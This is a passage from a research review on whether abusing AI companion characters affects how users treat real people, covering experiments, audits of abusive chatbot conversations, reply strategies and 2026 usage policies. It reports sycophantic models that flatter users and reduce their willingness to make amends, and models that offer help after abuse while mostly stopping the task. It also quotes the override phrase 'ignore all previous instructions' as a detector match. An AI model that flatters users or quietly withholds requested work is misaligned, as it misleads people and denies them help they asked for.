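Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, recruited 1,261 people online to work with a partner on a funny caption for a photograph. Some believed the partner was an AI and others a person called Alex. The partner was GPT-4 in both cases, with slightly different instructions so that Alex would sound human. After two and a half minutes, participants gave a score from 1 to 10 to another caption ("Im bearly full!") that they thought a participant called Taylor had written.

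People who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor lower ratings (*d* = 0.24 in the first experiment). In the second experiment, *d* was 0.24 for a rating that Taylor would supposedly see and 0.21 for one that only the researchers would see. The effect is therefore unlikely to come only from people being blunter when they expected Taylor to see the rating.

Participants had also been more demanding and less warm toward the supposed AI, though about as polite. Tey and colleagues think the demanding attitude spilled over into the ratings. They ruled out the possibility that Taylor's joke suffered by comparison with better jokes from the AI group, because 946 other people judged the captions from the two groups equally funny.

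But the researchers didn't assign anyone to be demanding, so the attitude may not have caused the harsh ratings. They also had no group that wrote captions alone, so they can't rule out that a few minutes with a friendly stranger called Alex made people more generous than usual. In that case, the AI did no harm and just didn't have the same good effect. Rating a bad pun harshly is also very different from aggression.

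Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, ran much larger experiments. Their 4,171 American participants made 83,411 decisions in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by being selfish but both do better if both cooperate. Participants first played ten rounds with a simple program, which was described to them as either a bot or a human. The program always cooperated, always acted selfishly, chose at random or played tit for tat, copying the participant's last move. Everyone then played ten rounds with another participant.

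People cooperated less with a bot than with a supposed human, and then cooperated less with the real person they played afterward. Having played a bot multiplied the odds of cooperating with that person by 0.48 in the first experiment and by 0.74 in the second. With the smaller effect, someone who would have cooperated 60% of the time after a supposed human partner would do so about 53% of the time after a bot.

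The second figure is the better estimate. In the first experiment, people who had played a bot were more likely to suspect that their next partner was fake too, which could explain why they cooperated less. Harrell and Traeger also paired people whose earlier partners had behaved the same way, so two people who had just played selfish partners could make each other less cooperative. In the second experiment they paired people at random, and the difference in suspicion disappeared.

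Participants in the second experiment also reported how much empathy they felt for their first partner before the game began, and those expecting a bot reported less. Adjusting for empathy moved the estimate from 0.74 to 0.82, so lower empathy might account for about a third of the effect.

The first partner's behaviour also had an effect, which was about the same size whether that partner was a bot or a supposed human. People whose partner had always been selfish gradually became less cooperative with the next person than people whose partner had chosen at random. People whose partner had played tit for tat or had always cooperated were more cooperative at first, although in the second experiment this wore off by about the middle of the ten rounds.

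The bot that always cooperated is the nearest thing here to a compliant character. Participants took advantage of it more than they did of an equally generous human, yet they still treated the next person better than did participants whose partner had chosen at random. This counts against the rehearsal argument, since it suggests that dealing with a compliant partner doesn't automatically teach people to exploit everyone. But many participants chose to cooperate with the bot, unlike a user who belittles Mara all evening.

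### Unfair machines and machines with feelings

In most violent roleplay on Character.AI, the user plays the weaker character. The most relevant experiments are in *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2025), where participants were treated badly themselves. Either an AI or a human gave them an unfair share of money or tasks. In a second game, they could give up some of their own reward to punish a selfish player.

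| Experiment | Participants | Punished after an unfair AI | Punished after an unfair human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| 2a, a year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 77.8% | 87.7% |
| 2b, a year after its release | 521 | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| 3, with real rewards | 1,004 | 64.0% | 77.4% |

The rates are much higher in the later experiments, probably because the researchers added a fair player, whom participants could reward while punishing the selfish one. In every experiment, people were less willing to punish after an AI had been unfair to them. Zhang and colleagues found that people blamed the AI less than they blamed a human, and think this left them with less desire to punish injustice.

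That result may reflect anger more than indifference. Someone cheated by a person may still be angry enough to punish the next cheat, and the experiments had no comparison group that received a fair share, so we don't know what people do when nothing has annoyed them. If the result did extend to roleplay, users who regularly play the frightened spouse might become slower to object when they see someone mistreat another person, though they wouldn't necessarily treat anyone worse themselves.

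Participants in the experiments reported in *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) did not interact with a machine. In the first experiment, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a humanoid robot, either dancing or running an obstacle course. They then considered proposals to replace factory workers' meals with shakes, house workers in tiny capsule rooms and make them wear tracking wristbands. Those who saw the robot dance thought it had more of a mind than those who saw it run the course, and they were more willing to support the proposals, averaging 3.04 on a 1-to-7 scale compared with 2.64 (*d* = 0.38).

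Kim and McGill explain this by assimilation. When a machine seems to have feelings, people mentally group it with humans. Because the machine still seems less than fully human, including it lowers their view of what humans are like. If this is right, the effect should reverse when the machine is too strange to group with people. In a second experiment with 451 participants, some read that Atlas also had infrared and X-ray vision. Among them, those who saw it dance rated people as more human than those who saw it run the course did. Mood would not easily explain that reversal.

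*Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025) describes three further experiments. In one, 651 people read about an AI therapist that responded to emotions, an AI that diagnosed illnesses or a program that analysed surveys. Only the therapist made readers see other people as less human. In another, 280 people read about harsh working conditions at Amazon and then chose between gift cards from Amazon and Costco. Those who had earlier read that AI had remarkable emotional abilities were more likely to choose Amazon. In the last, 331 people could donate a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of a company's customer service staff. They were less likely to donate if they had read that the company's virtual assistant was emotionally skilled.

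These acts of indifference toward strangers are small, and so was the difference in how people saw the robot. On average, people rated its capacity to feel at 1.76 out of 7 if it danced and 1.45 if it didn't, so hardly anyone thought it felt much. Still, like Guingrich and Graziano's schema argument, the assimilation account implies that more lifelike machines have more influence on how people treat each other. But it applies to any warm and convincing companion, including one whose user is always kind to it, so it gives no reason to think that abusing Mara is worse for the user than chatting with her.

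### Telling ChatGPT to be ashamed

The experiment closest to abusive roleplay assigned some people to be unpleasant. Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, asked American supervisors to work with ChatGPT on a public statement for a company whose toys had made children ill, and then on an ethical dilemma about the same company. After ChatGPT's initial answers, some participants had to express anger at it, some had to blame it and tell it to feel ashamed, some had to praise it and tell it to feel proud, and the rest kept a neutral tone.

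Everyone then answered an email from an imaginary subordinate, Jamie, who admitted forgetting an important test before a product release. They had five minutes and were asked to write as they would at work, without AI. To catch AI use, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to include the word "oblivious", and dropped 19 replies that contained it. Two raters who didn't know what each participant had done scored 151 replies on scales from 1 to 5.

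| Rating of the reply to Jamie | After blaming ChatGPT | After praising it |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 2.21 | 1.38 |
| Hostility | 2.08 | 1.21 |
| Disappointment | 2.78 | 1.61 |

Jamie's email was a good test because he had made a mistake, much as ChatGPT supposedly had, and participants had just practised blaming someone for poor work. According to the general aggression model, this sort of resemblance should bring a script to mind.

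But Bernays and colleagues report a difference only between people who blamed ChatGPT and people who praised it. Blaming it may have made people harsher to Jamie, or praising it may have made them kinder. A comparison with the neutral group would help to separate these possibilities, but they don't report one. They also don't report any difference for the people who expressed anger, although anger is at least as close to abuse as blame is.

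The differences are also suspiciously large. If the groups were of equal size, the *d* for hostility was about 0.8, more than three times what Tey and colleagues found, and each group had fewer than 40 people. Small experiments that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate effects. About a quarter of the 200 people recruited are missing from the analysis of the emails. If people who were reluctant to shame a chatbot were more likely to drop out or break the rules, the people left in the blame group would have been harsher from the start.

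Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. Someone who has just followed instructions to scold ChatGPT, and then gets an email from an employee who has made a mistake, could reasonably think they are supposed to scold the employee too. The employee, Jamie, didn't exist, so a harsh reply hurt no one.

### Weeks of use

These experiments measured behaviour within minutes, whereas the rehearsal argument is about effects over months. Longer studies have measured different things. Gu and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which people who talked to Woebot, a therapy chatbot, became less depressed over two weeks than people who only received information. A chatbot can evidently change how someone feels after the conversation ends, but the trial didn't test how participants treated other people.

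In a four-week trial of chatbot use, people who used the chatbot more became more emotionally dependent on it and reported less contact with other people. The trial randomly assigned people to different versions of the chatbot, but they chose how much to use it, and there was no group without one. Lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more. Even if the chatbot did reduce contact with others, that wouldn't show that it made people crueler to them.

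Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes an experiment in which people asked for advice on their own conflicts from a model that either flattered them or didn't. Those who were flattered were less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. The effect carried over to a real relationship, though the researchers didn't vary how users treated the model.

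### People who keep machines separate

Parents have worried for years that children who order Alexa around will do the same to people. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (2021), Hiniker, Wang and colleagues tested this by teaching children a new habit. An animated or robotic agent sometimes spoke too slowly, and the children learned to say "bungo" to speed it up. Later, a parent and a researcher each slowed their speech while talking to the child.

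Only 18% of the children said "bungo" to the researcher, according to The Loh Down on Science. They used it more freely with another agent, and as a joke with their parents. Hiniker told GeekWire that children took the "socially safe route" with a stranger. The University of Washington's *Do Alexa and Siri make kids bossier?* answers "Probably not".

This is good evidence that even children can confine a habit to the right setting, which supports the argument from fiction. But "bungo" is a nonsense word that the children knew only from the experiment, so they could easily tell where it belonged. Insults to Mara are ordinary words that could also be used against a wife. The children also carried the habit over to their parents, with whom they felt free to use it. If adults are similar, an experiment that measures politeness to strangers could miss carry-over to partners.

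Adults who give curt orders to voice assistants don't seem to be ruder to people either. In *Thank You, Siri*, Burton and Gaskin (2019) surveyed and observed 274 people and found little reason for concern, although they had expected to find some, according to BYU Marriott, their business school. The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reports that the participants were all college students and that the researchers wanted to study more lifelike devices next. A survey can't show how the same people would have behaved without Siri. Also, a command like "set a timer" is curt, which is very different from contemptuous.

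### Who abuses robots

When people who abuse machines are also unpleasant to people, the simpler explanation is often that unpleasant people are more likely to abuse machines. In *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*, Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela (2018) identified 20 Twitter users who had abused Bina48 or Sophia, two humanlike robots with their own accounts, and 20 who had written to the robots without abuse. They counted any dehumanising remark as abuse, from sexual or racist comments to calling a robot stupid, and collected 50 other tweets that each user had posted around the same time.

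Among the users who had abused a robot, 15% of those tweets were abusive, compared with 3% for the others. That is a *d* of 1.07, but with only 40 people the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 1.7. A single tweet at a robot is unlikely to have made people five times as abusive, so nearly all of this gap must come from differences that already existed. Strait and colleagues couldn't tell whether these people had hostile personalities or were just having a bad week.

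The study reported only a combined figure for the 50 tweets, half of which came before the message to the robot and half after. Comparing the two halves would have been a rough check for carry-over, since a rise in the second half would have hinted that abusing the robot made things worse.

The gap is more than four times the effect Tey and colleagues found in their experiment, so selection could easily hide a real effect in a survey of roleplay.

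### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that assigns people to abuse an AI character and then measures how they treat a person. In 2025, Lima and Morisseau called for similar research that would combine controlled experiments with studies that follow users over time.

To extend the comparison between belittling Mara and arguing with her civilly, researchers could randomly assign adults to four groups. The first would belittle a Mara who apologises, and the second a Mara who objects and eventually walks out. The third would play an ordinary evening with her, including the civil argument, and the fourth would spend the time on a crossword. Beforehand, the researchers would anger half of each group with an insulting comment on an essay they had written, as Bushman did in his punching bag experiments.

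| Comparison | What it would mean if the first group treated people worse |
|---|---|
| Abusing a compliant Mara, against an ordinary evening | Abusing a compliant character carries over |
| Abusing a compliant Mara, against a resisting one | Her submission adds to the harm |
| An ordinary evening, against a crossword | Roleplay with an AI does some harm even without abuse |

For the angry participants, catharsis theory predicts the opposite result, and the argument from fiction implies no difference. Results from the calm participants would be the first good evidence about users who simply enjoy the scene.

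The outcome should be how participants treat a real person who does something mildly annoying. Each participant could work online with a volunteer who sends the wrong file, then write the volunteer a message and decide how to divide a small bonus between them. This resembles Jamie's email, except that the volunteer exists and gets less money if the participant is mean. Raters who don't know the participant's group would score the message for contempt.

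#### How many people it would need

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need approximately this many people in each:

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

By this calculation, detecting the *d* of 0.24 that Tey and colleagues found would take about 272 people per group, or 1,088 in all. But published effects tend to shrink when other researchers repeat the work. Half that effect would be a *d* of 0.12, which is equivalent to an *r* of 0.06 in the research on violent games. Detecting it would take about 1,090 people per group, or 4,360 in all, only slightly more than Harrell and Traeger recruited.

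Those numbers are for angry and calm participants combined. Testing whether anger changes the effect is harder, because it means comparing two differences, each with its own error. If the effect of abuse were 0.24 larger in angry people than in calm ones, the researchers would need about 545 people in each of the eight combinations of group and mood to detect this, which again comes to 4,360. A stricter threshold to allow for the three comparisons in the table would raise the 272 to about 364.

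Researchers would also learn little about habits from a single evening. They would need participants to repeat their scenes several times a week for perhaps a month, and would test them again some weeks after the last one. If 30% dropped out by then, each group would have to start with 389 people to finish with 272. The researchers should also analyse everyone in their assigned groups, including people who refused to be cruel. Otherwise the abuse groups would increasingly consist of people who didn't mind being cruel.

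Participants might hold back because they know researchers will read the transcripts. A null result from people who called Mara "a bit careless" would be worthless, so the raters should score the cruelty of the scenes as well.

#### Whether it would be ethical

An ethics committee would probably approve the version that lasts one evening. The committee at Zurich allowed Bernays and colleagues to have people tell ChatGPT to be ashamed. Bushman angered 600 students and let them set noise blasts for an opponent who didn't exist. Participants would need to know in advance that they might have to write abuse, which would put some people off and make the sample less typical. People who have been in an abusive relationship might find the scenes very distressing, so the researchers should screen for that. The volunteers would have to agree to receive rude messages.

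A month of abusive roleplay is harder to justify, because the people most at risk are the participants' partners, who haven't agreed to take part. Suppose the roleplay raised everyone's aggression by a *d* of 0.12 and the effect lasted. By the same calculation as for violent games, the share of very aggressive people would rise from 2.3% to 3.0%. With 1,090 people in each of the two abuse groups, that would be about 16 more very aggressive people. Researchers could reduce the risk by stopping early if participants' behaviour got worse and by excluding anyone with a history of violence, but that exclusion would remove the users a company most needs to know about.

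Companion apps already offer these scenes to anyone who wants them, without screening users or checking the results. Defenders of the trial could cite this, but a company's carelessness doesn't entitle a researcher to recruit people who would never have tried such scenes.

A better option for the long trial might be to recruit people who already bully characters and pay a random half of them to stop for two months, so that nobody has to start abusing anything. The researchers could check the app's records to confirm that they had stopped. If the roleplay is an outlet, the people who stop should treat their partners worse than those who carry on, and if it is rehearsal, they should treat them better. The main difficulty is that people who give up any favourite pastime may be irritable for a while, and in the first few weeks this would look just like the loss of an outlet. To tell the two apart,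 the researchers could also pay some keen players of an ordinary game to give it up.

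## How a character's reply changes what the user does next

A company can decide how Mara replies to users, though not how they treat her, and it has options besides complying or refusing. Suppose a user playing her husband has just told her that nobody else would have her.

| Reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Submit | "You're right. Thank you for staying with me." |
| Apologise | "I'm sorry about the flat. I'll clean it now." |
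| Object in character | "Don't speak to me like that." |
| Leave the scene | Mara takes her coat and goes to her sister's. |
| Let the story impose consequences | A neighbour who heard the shouting confronts him on the stairs. |
| Step out of character to check in | "Can I pause the story? Is something like this happening at home?" |
| Refuse | "I don't want to continue this scene." |
| End the conversation | The app closes the chat. |

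Mara is compliant only if she submits or apologises. If she objects or leaves, or the story turns against her husband, she has limits but the roleplay continues. A check-in, a refusal or a closed chat interrupts it. A model can combine these responses, for example by having Mara object once and walk out if he keeps going.

If the rehearsal argument is right, Mara's limits could help by showing the user that bullying fails, or by cutting his practice short. But a user who meets resistance may get angrier, or enjoy himself more. Nobody seems to have compared different replies in abusive roleplay, so the evidence comes from people insulting assistants, people arguing on Reddit and people asking for advice.

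### How models reply to repeated insults

Models already differ widely in how they respond to abusive users. For *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026), Guey, Zhang and colleagues ran scripted conversations in July 2026 with eight configurations, each a particular model as supplied by a particular service. Each conversation began with a harmless request, such as help with code or a piece of writing. Over the next four messages, the scripted user became frustrated, then insulting, then personally abusive, while the task stayed the same. Each configuration had 48 conversations, half in English and half in Chinese.

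Three other AI models judged the replies. They counted a reply as hard disengagement only if the model said it wouldn't continue and offered no way to resume, so an offer to help once the insults stopped didn't count. Soft withdrawal meant any other step back, such as pausing. The table shows how many of the 48 replies to the last and most abusive message fit each description; a reply could fit several.

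| Model | Hard disengagement | Soft withdrawal | Offered further help | Did some of the task | Objected to the abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 11 | 21 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3 Max | 13 | 17 | 24 | 16 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 12 | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31 | 48 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 42 | 48 | 7 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 38 | 36 |
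| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 48 | 44 | 36 |

Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 usually objected to the insults and kept working. The two Claude models always offered further help but had mostly stopped doing the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended half of its conversations, typically with a line such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here", and never mentioned the abuse. The figures for soft withdrawal are the least reliable, because human coders agreed with the AI judges less often on soft withdrawal than on hard disengagement.

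The roleplay equivalent of offering help without giving any would be for Mara to say she'll talk when her husband calms down, and until then do nothing he can react to. The story wouldn't end, but the user would have little to respond to.

However, a model that says it is leaving may not stay away. The scripted user always sent a fifth message, even in the four conversations where the model had disengaged after the fourth message. The model disengaged again in only one of those four conversations.

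Guey and colleagues measured what models wrote, not how people reacted, so their results can't show which reply makes a user kinder. They also didn't test roleplay. The scripted user spoke as himself when he insulted the assistant, and the researchers didn't instruct the model to adopt a persona. A model that ends half of the coding sessions in which a user abuses it might still play a submissive wife for hours if the user sets up that story. In the companion-app screenshots that Chu and colleagues collected, characters usually did play along, although those apps ran on much older models.

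### Why hostility follows apologies

The audit by Zeng and colleagues is the largest study of how real users behave after different replies. It covers 777,453 English conversations with 25 models, including about 1.5 million messages from users. The conversations took place between April and August 2023, mostly on Chatbot Arena, a site where people try out and compare models.

The researchers used two detectors to look for mistreatment. One matched word patterns for insults, threats, attempts to override the model's rules and similar pressure on the assistant. The other, OpenAI's moderation tool, labels harassing or hateful text regardless of its target. The two barely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A user who asks for a racist joke can set off the moderation tool without abusing the assistant, while "ignore all previous instructions"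 matches the word patterns but contains nothing toxic.

Together, the word list and the harassment labels flagged 3.0% of user messages. An AI judge then read samples of the flagged messages, and Zeng and colleagues used the share it considered genuine to lower the estimate to 0.90%. The judge was told to treat fiction and roleplay as false alarms when checking matches from the word list, so the 0.90% leaves out much of the abuse of characters. It may also miss some abuse of assistants, since a human reader found four cases among 29 messages that neither detector had flagged.

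The researchers paired 721,020 replies with the user's next message to study what happens after an apology. By the word list, 3.16% of messages after an apology were hostile, compared with 1.66% after other replies. When the researchers adjusted for other features of the conversation, such as the length of the reply, the odds of hostility were 1.56 times as high after an apology using the word list, and 2.19 times as high using the moderation tool.

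The link between apologies and later hostility may not mean that an apologetic Mara invites more abuse, because assistants often apologise for mistakes, and a mistake could annoy the user whatever the assistant says about it. In a small sample that Zeng and colleagues checked, more than half of the genuine apologies came without any attempt to fix the problem. Hostile users also tended to stay hostile, and allowing for whether the user's previous message was hostile lowered the two odds ratios to 1.25 and 1.64. Hostility was also more common after refusals, by about as much as after apologies, perhaps because people who ask for things a model refuses are more hostile to begin with.

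Across 24 models, however, those that apologised more often received less hostility after their replies, with a correlation of −0.47. The two findings are compatible. Suppose one model apologises in 10% of its replies, and its users are hostile after 2% of the apologies and 1% of the other replies. A second model has more hostile users and apologises in only 2% of its replies. Its users are hostile after 6% of the apologies and 3% of the other replies. Hostility is twice as common after an apology in both models, but the model that apologises more gets a hostile response to only 1.1% of all its replies, compared with about 3.1% for the other.

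Harassment rates seem to differ between the real models mostly because different people used them. The share of conversations with harassment ranged from 0.54% for claude-1, an early Anthropic model, to 7.21% for fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model. Models differed far more in how often users were hostile in their first message, before the model had replied, than in how often users were hostile later. Zeng and colleagues think base models and "uncensored" ones attract people who want explicit or hostile exchanges. If an app with submissive characters turned out to have unusually cruel users, the reason could likewise be that it attracted people who were already cruel.

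Zeng and colleagues make no causal claim and say testing one would require an experiment. Their results would also be hard to apply to companion apps. People on Chatbot Arena are often testing the limits of an unfamiliar model, sometimes with a trick copied from elsewhere, and an apology there usually means they didn't get what they asked for. A companion-app user who has roleplayed a marriage to Mara for months may have started the scene to get the apology.

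### Experiments that varied the reply

Researchers can avoid the problem of apologies following mistakes by choosing the machine's replies themselves. *Empathy Is All You Need* (Chin, Molefi and Yi, 2020) compared agents that responded to verbal abuse with empathy, avoidance or a counterattack. According to a later summary in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021), the empathetic agent was better than the avoidant one at evoking emotions that reduce aggression, and the counterattacking agent was no better than the avoidant one.

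Those participants were volunteers who weren't anonymous and rated their own emotions. They might have reported feelings that made them look decent, and someone who feels sorry may still do the same thing again. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, asked crowd workers to judge replies to other people's abuse, and polite refusals consistently scored well. A company could use these ratings to choose a reply that people find appropriate, but they don't show which reply stops an abuser.

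Li and colleagues measured how often users who said something offensive to a chatbot did so again. The chatbot was available on Amazon's Alexa devices, and between May and August 2020 it had 13,276 conversations in which users made offensive remarks. More than half of these remarks were sexual. The bot used one style of reply throughout each conversation.

| Style of reply | Example | Users who offended again |
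|---|---|---|
| Avoid | "I'd rather not talk about that." | 91.8% |
| Ask why | "Why did you say that?" | 95.2% |
| Avoid and change the subject | The same line, then "So, who's your favorite musician?" | 46.6% |
| Object and change the subject | "I don't think we should be talking about that", then the question | 47.1% |
| Sympathise and change the subject | "Sorry to disappoint", then the question | 43.2% |

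Changing the subject roughly halved repeat offences and delayed the rest. Among users who offended again, those who got only an avoidant reply almost always did so in their next message, while those who also got a new topic took about seven turns on average. Using the user's name seemed to help slightly, but only together with a new topic.

The sympathetic reply included an apology, and users who got it used offensive language slightly less than those who got the avoidant reply with the same question. The difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that apologies provoke abuse. This is another reason to doubt that the apologies caused the hostility in Zeng's data.

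Objecting instead of avoiding made almost no difference to how many users offended again. Given the number of conversations, the true effect probably lies between about 3 percentage points fewer repeat offenders and 4 points more, so objecting didn't reform or provoke many users. Li and colleagues never tested an objection without a change of subject, such as Mara saying "Don't speak to me like that" and then waiting.

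In a story, the equivalent of asking about musicians would be an event that gives the user something else to do, such as Mara's sister ringing the doorbell or the landlord phoning about the rent. The user could go along with it without having to admit that he had done anything wrong. But a user who opened the app to bully Mara can ignore the interruption, whereas someone who invited a chatbot to talk might not much mind the topic.

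Changing the subject, for example with a doorbell, might shorten the rehearsal but also leave the user believing that bullying has no consequences. Li and colleagues warn that if a bot never says what was wrong, users could come to believe that their offences will go unnoticed in real life. In Bandura's film experiment, children copied an attack that had no consequences about as much as one that was rewarded. Objecting first had no measurable downside in the Alexa experiment, so it would make sense for Mara to object before she answers the door.

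Users offended again slightly more often after being asked "Why did you say that?" than after plain avoidance, and their answers often just repeated the abuse. This is a small warning about check-ins, since asking a user to explain his cruelty may prompt more of it. Asking whether the user is all right, or whether the story is about someone real, is a different kind of check-in.

### Politer chats and later behaviour

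A user who treats a chatbot better may still treat people just as badly. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) recruited 893 Reddit users shortly after moderators had removed one of their comments and software had rated it toxic. Most of them talked to a chatbot that tried to make them reflect on how they behaved online, and a control group did not.

The first set of bots focused on the removed comment, and participants were hostile in 29% of the conversations. Many found the bots condescending, and one asked whether the bot's actual purpose was "to piss me off". The researchers then wrote more casual bots, which opened with a general question such as what makes an online conversation productive. Hostility fell to 11% of conversations, and the share in which people reflected on their own behaviour rose from 12% to 34%.

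The new bots may not be the only reason for the improvement. The second invitation didn't mention the removed comment, and only 9% of people accepted it, compared with 20% for the first, so the two sets of bots may have talked to different kinds of people. Still, the result fits Lima and Morisseau's prediction that lecturing abusive users backfires.

Foote and colleagues then examined what participants posted on Reddit over the following month. None of the bots produced a statistically significant reduction in toxic comments compared with the control group. Some people who had expressed remorse may have meant it and slipped back into old habits. People who were more hostile beforehand were also less likely to have a good conversation, so the bots may have worked best on people who were less hostile to begin with.

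The conversations in the experiment were short, with a median of three messages from each side, and a current model might do better than the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 bots it used. Users also spend far longer with Mara. But the null result weakens the hope that a well-judged reply will improve how users treat other people, and it shows why a company shouldn't take a drop in insults to Mara as proof that her users are behaving better at home.

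### Human-like characters and frustration

People may also react to a reply differently if the machine seems human. *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents* (Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023) reports two online experiments in which people used either a human-like chatbot or a plainer one. In the first, with 175 participants, both chatbots worked properly, and the human-like design did not increase frustration or aggression. In the second, with 201 participants, both made a series of errors. Participants who were more frustrated were more aggressive, especially if they were impulsive.

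People who saw the chatbot as more human were more frustrated by its errors, perhaps because they expected more of it. But they were also more satisfied with the service, which reduced their frustration, and when they did become aggressive, they were less likely to use the most offensive words. These links are less certain than a difference between the two designs would be, because the researchers couldn't assign how human each participant found the chatbot.

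The experiments are mainly about people losing their temper with a faulty service. Many users who abuse Mara aren't frustrated with the app, so fixing its errors wouldn't change what they want from the scene. But a refusal could cause the same kind of frustration. If Mara has put up with insults for weeks and the model suddenly recites a helpline number, the user may take that as a fault, and an impulsive user may start swearing at the model itself.

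A character who has had limits from the start might avoid this, because objecting would be part of who she is. She would also seem more human, which could make the abuse milder. But Guingrich and Graziano would expect a more human Mara to have more influence on how the user treats people, so milder abuse might not mean less harm.

### When the machine takes the user's side

Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter users too readily, offer better evidence that a compliant reply can affect how someone thinks about other people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they had behaved badly. Readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models' replies contradicted that judgment in 51% of cases.

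In the experiment closest to ordinary use, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers told one version to treat the person's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. Afterwards, people rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. On scales from 1 to 7, people who had talked to the version that treated their actions as justified rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than the other group, and 0.49 points less willing to make amends (95% CI 0.22 to 0.75). The effects were larger in another experiment, in which 804 people imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from Reddit and read a single AI reply to it.

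The final paper, published in *Science* in 2026, covers more than 2,400 participants and reports the same pattern, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). People thought the flattering and critical models were equally objective, so they didn't seem to notice the flattery.

The experiments had no neutral model, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. This matters less for designing Mara, because the choice is often between a character who accepts the user's behaviour and one who objects to it, which is close to the comparison Cheng and colleagues made. A more serious limitation is that they measured what people said they would do and didn't check whether anyone apologised.

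They also found that the flattering model mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and was less likely to raise that person's point of view. This could explain part of the effect. Similarly, a compliant Mara never says what the insult was like for her. If she objects, the user at least reads her side of the argument.

But the people in these experiments wanted a judgement about something real. A man who makes up an argument about a messy flat hasn't asked whether he was right, and Mara's apology needn't affect his opinion of his girlfriend. The experiments are much more relevant if he replays last night's argument and has Mara repeat what his girlfriend said. When Mara says "You're right", she is then judging a real argument, and the experiments suggest that he would become less inclined to apologise to his girlfriend for it.

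Warmth also seems to be separable from compliance. In the experiment with dilemmas from Reddit, Cheng and colleagues rewrote some replies to sound like a close friend, and the friendlier tone didn't change how right people thought they were. Mara could therefore be affectionate and still tell her husband that he was cruel. Users may prefer a character who flatters them, though. In both experiments, people rated the flattering model's answers as better and said they would be more likely to use it again.

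### Whether resistance provokes or entertains

Some users may enjoy Mara's resistance more than her submission, as Sparrow's argument about sex robots suggests. Chu and colleagues found that characters' replies became angrier just after a user's first very angry message. In one exchange, a user swears at a character, who screams back at him. Users chose to post screenshots of these exchanges, and other forum members often found them funny, so an outraged character can evidently be entertaining.

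This problem applies more to dramatic resistance than to limits in general. Foote's bots never replied angrily, even when people swore at them or tried to make them break their rules. Some of those people went on to have a proper conversation, and many others gave up. The Alexa bot also objected briefly and moved on immediately. Both cases suggest that an abuser gets less out of a short, calm objection than out of a fight, although neither team compared a calm bot with an angry one.

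For Mara, that would mean saying once that she won't be spoken to like that, and going to her sister's if it continues. The model should not continue the scene there with her husband hammering on the door, because that would give the user a chase to enjoy. The user can still write that she comes back and begs for forgiveness. If the model accepts that line, he learns that he only needs to push a little harder.

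A companion app could test this much as Li and colleagues tested their Alexa bot. It could randomly assign Mara's reply when a user first belittles her, then count how many users belittle her again within the next ten messages. If half of them normally would, the company would need about 1,560 users for each reply to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45%. It would also need to track users who quit or who rewrote Mara to be more obedient. Otherwise, if a reply drove the cruellest users to another app, the company could mistake their absence for better behaviour.

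## What refusal rules and character designs the evidence supports

Companies have to set their rules before anyone has run the experiments that would justify them. In late 2026, most published rules that apply to abusive roleplay cover what a model may write, but one company also restricts how people may treat the model.

### The rules in late 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models" in its *Usage Policy* since 12 November 2026. The company says the ban applies only to extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes and research on models are exempt.

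The main penalty is that Claude can end the conversation. Anthropic first gave some of its models this ability in August 2025, as a last resort after repeated attempts to redirect the user had failed. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the models can use it on the company's own products, Claude.ai and Claude Code. The policy also covers people who use Claude through another company's companion app, but it isn't clear how Anthropic would enforce the rule there. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) notes that Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude ends conversations. The new rule doesn't mention bans for cruel users, but Anthropic can suspend or cut off anyone it suspects of breaking any part of the policy.

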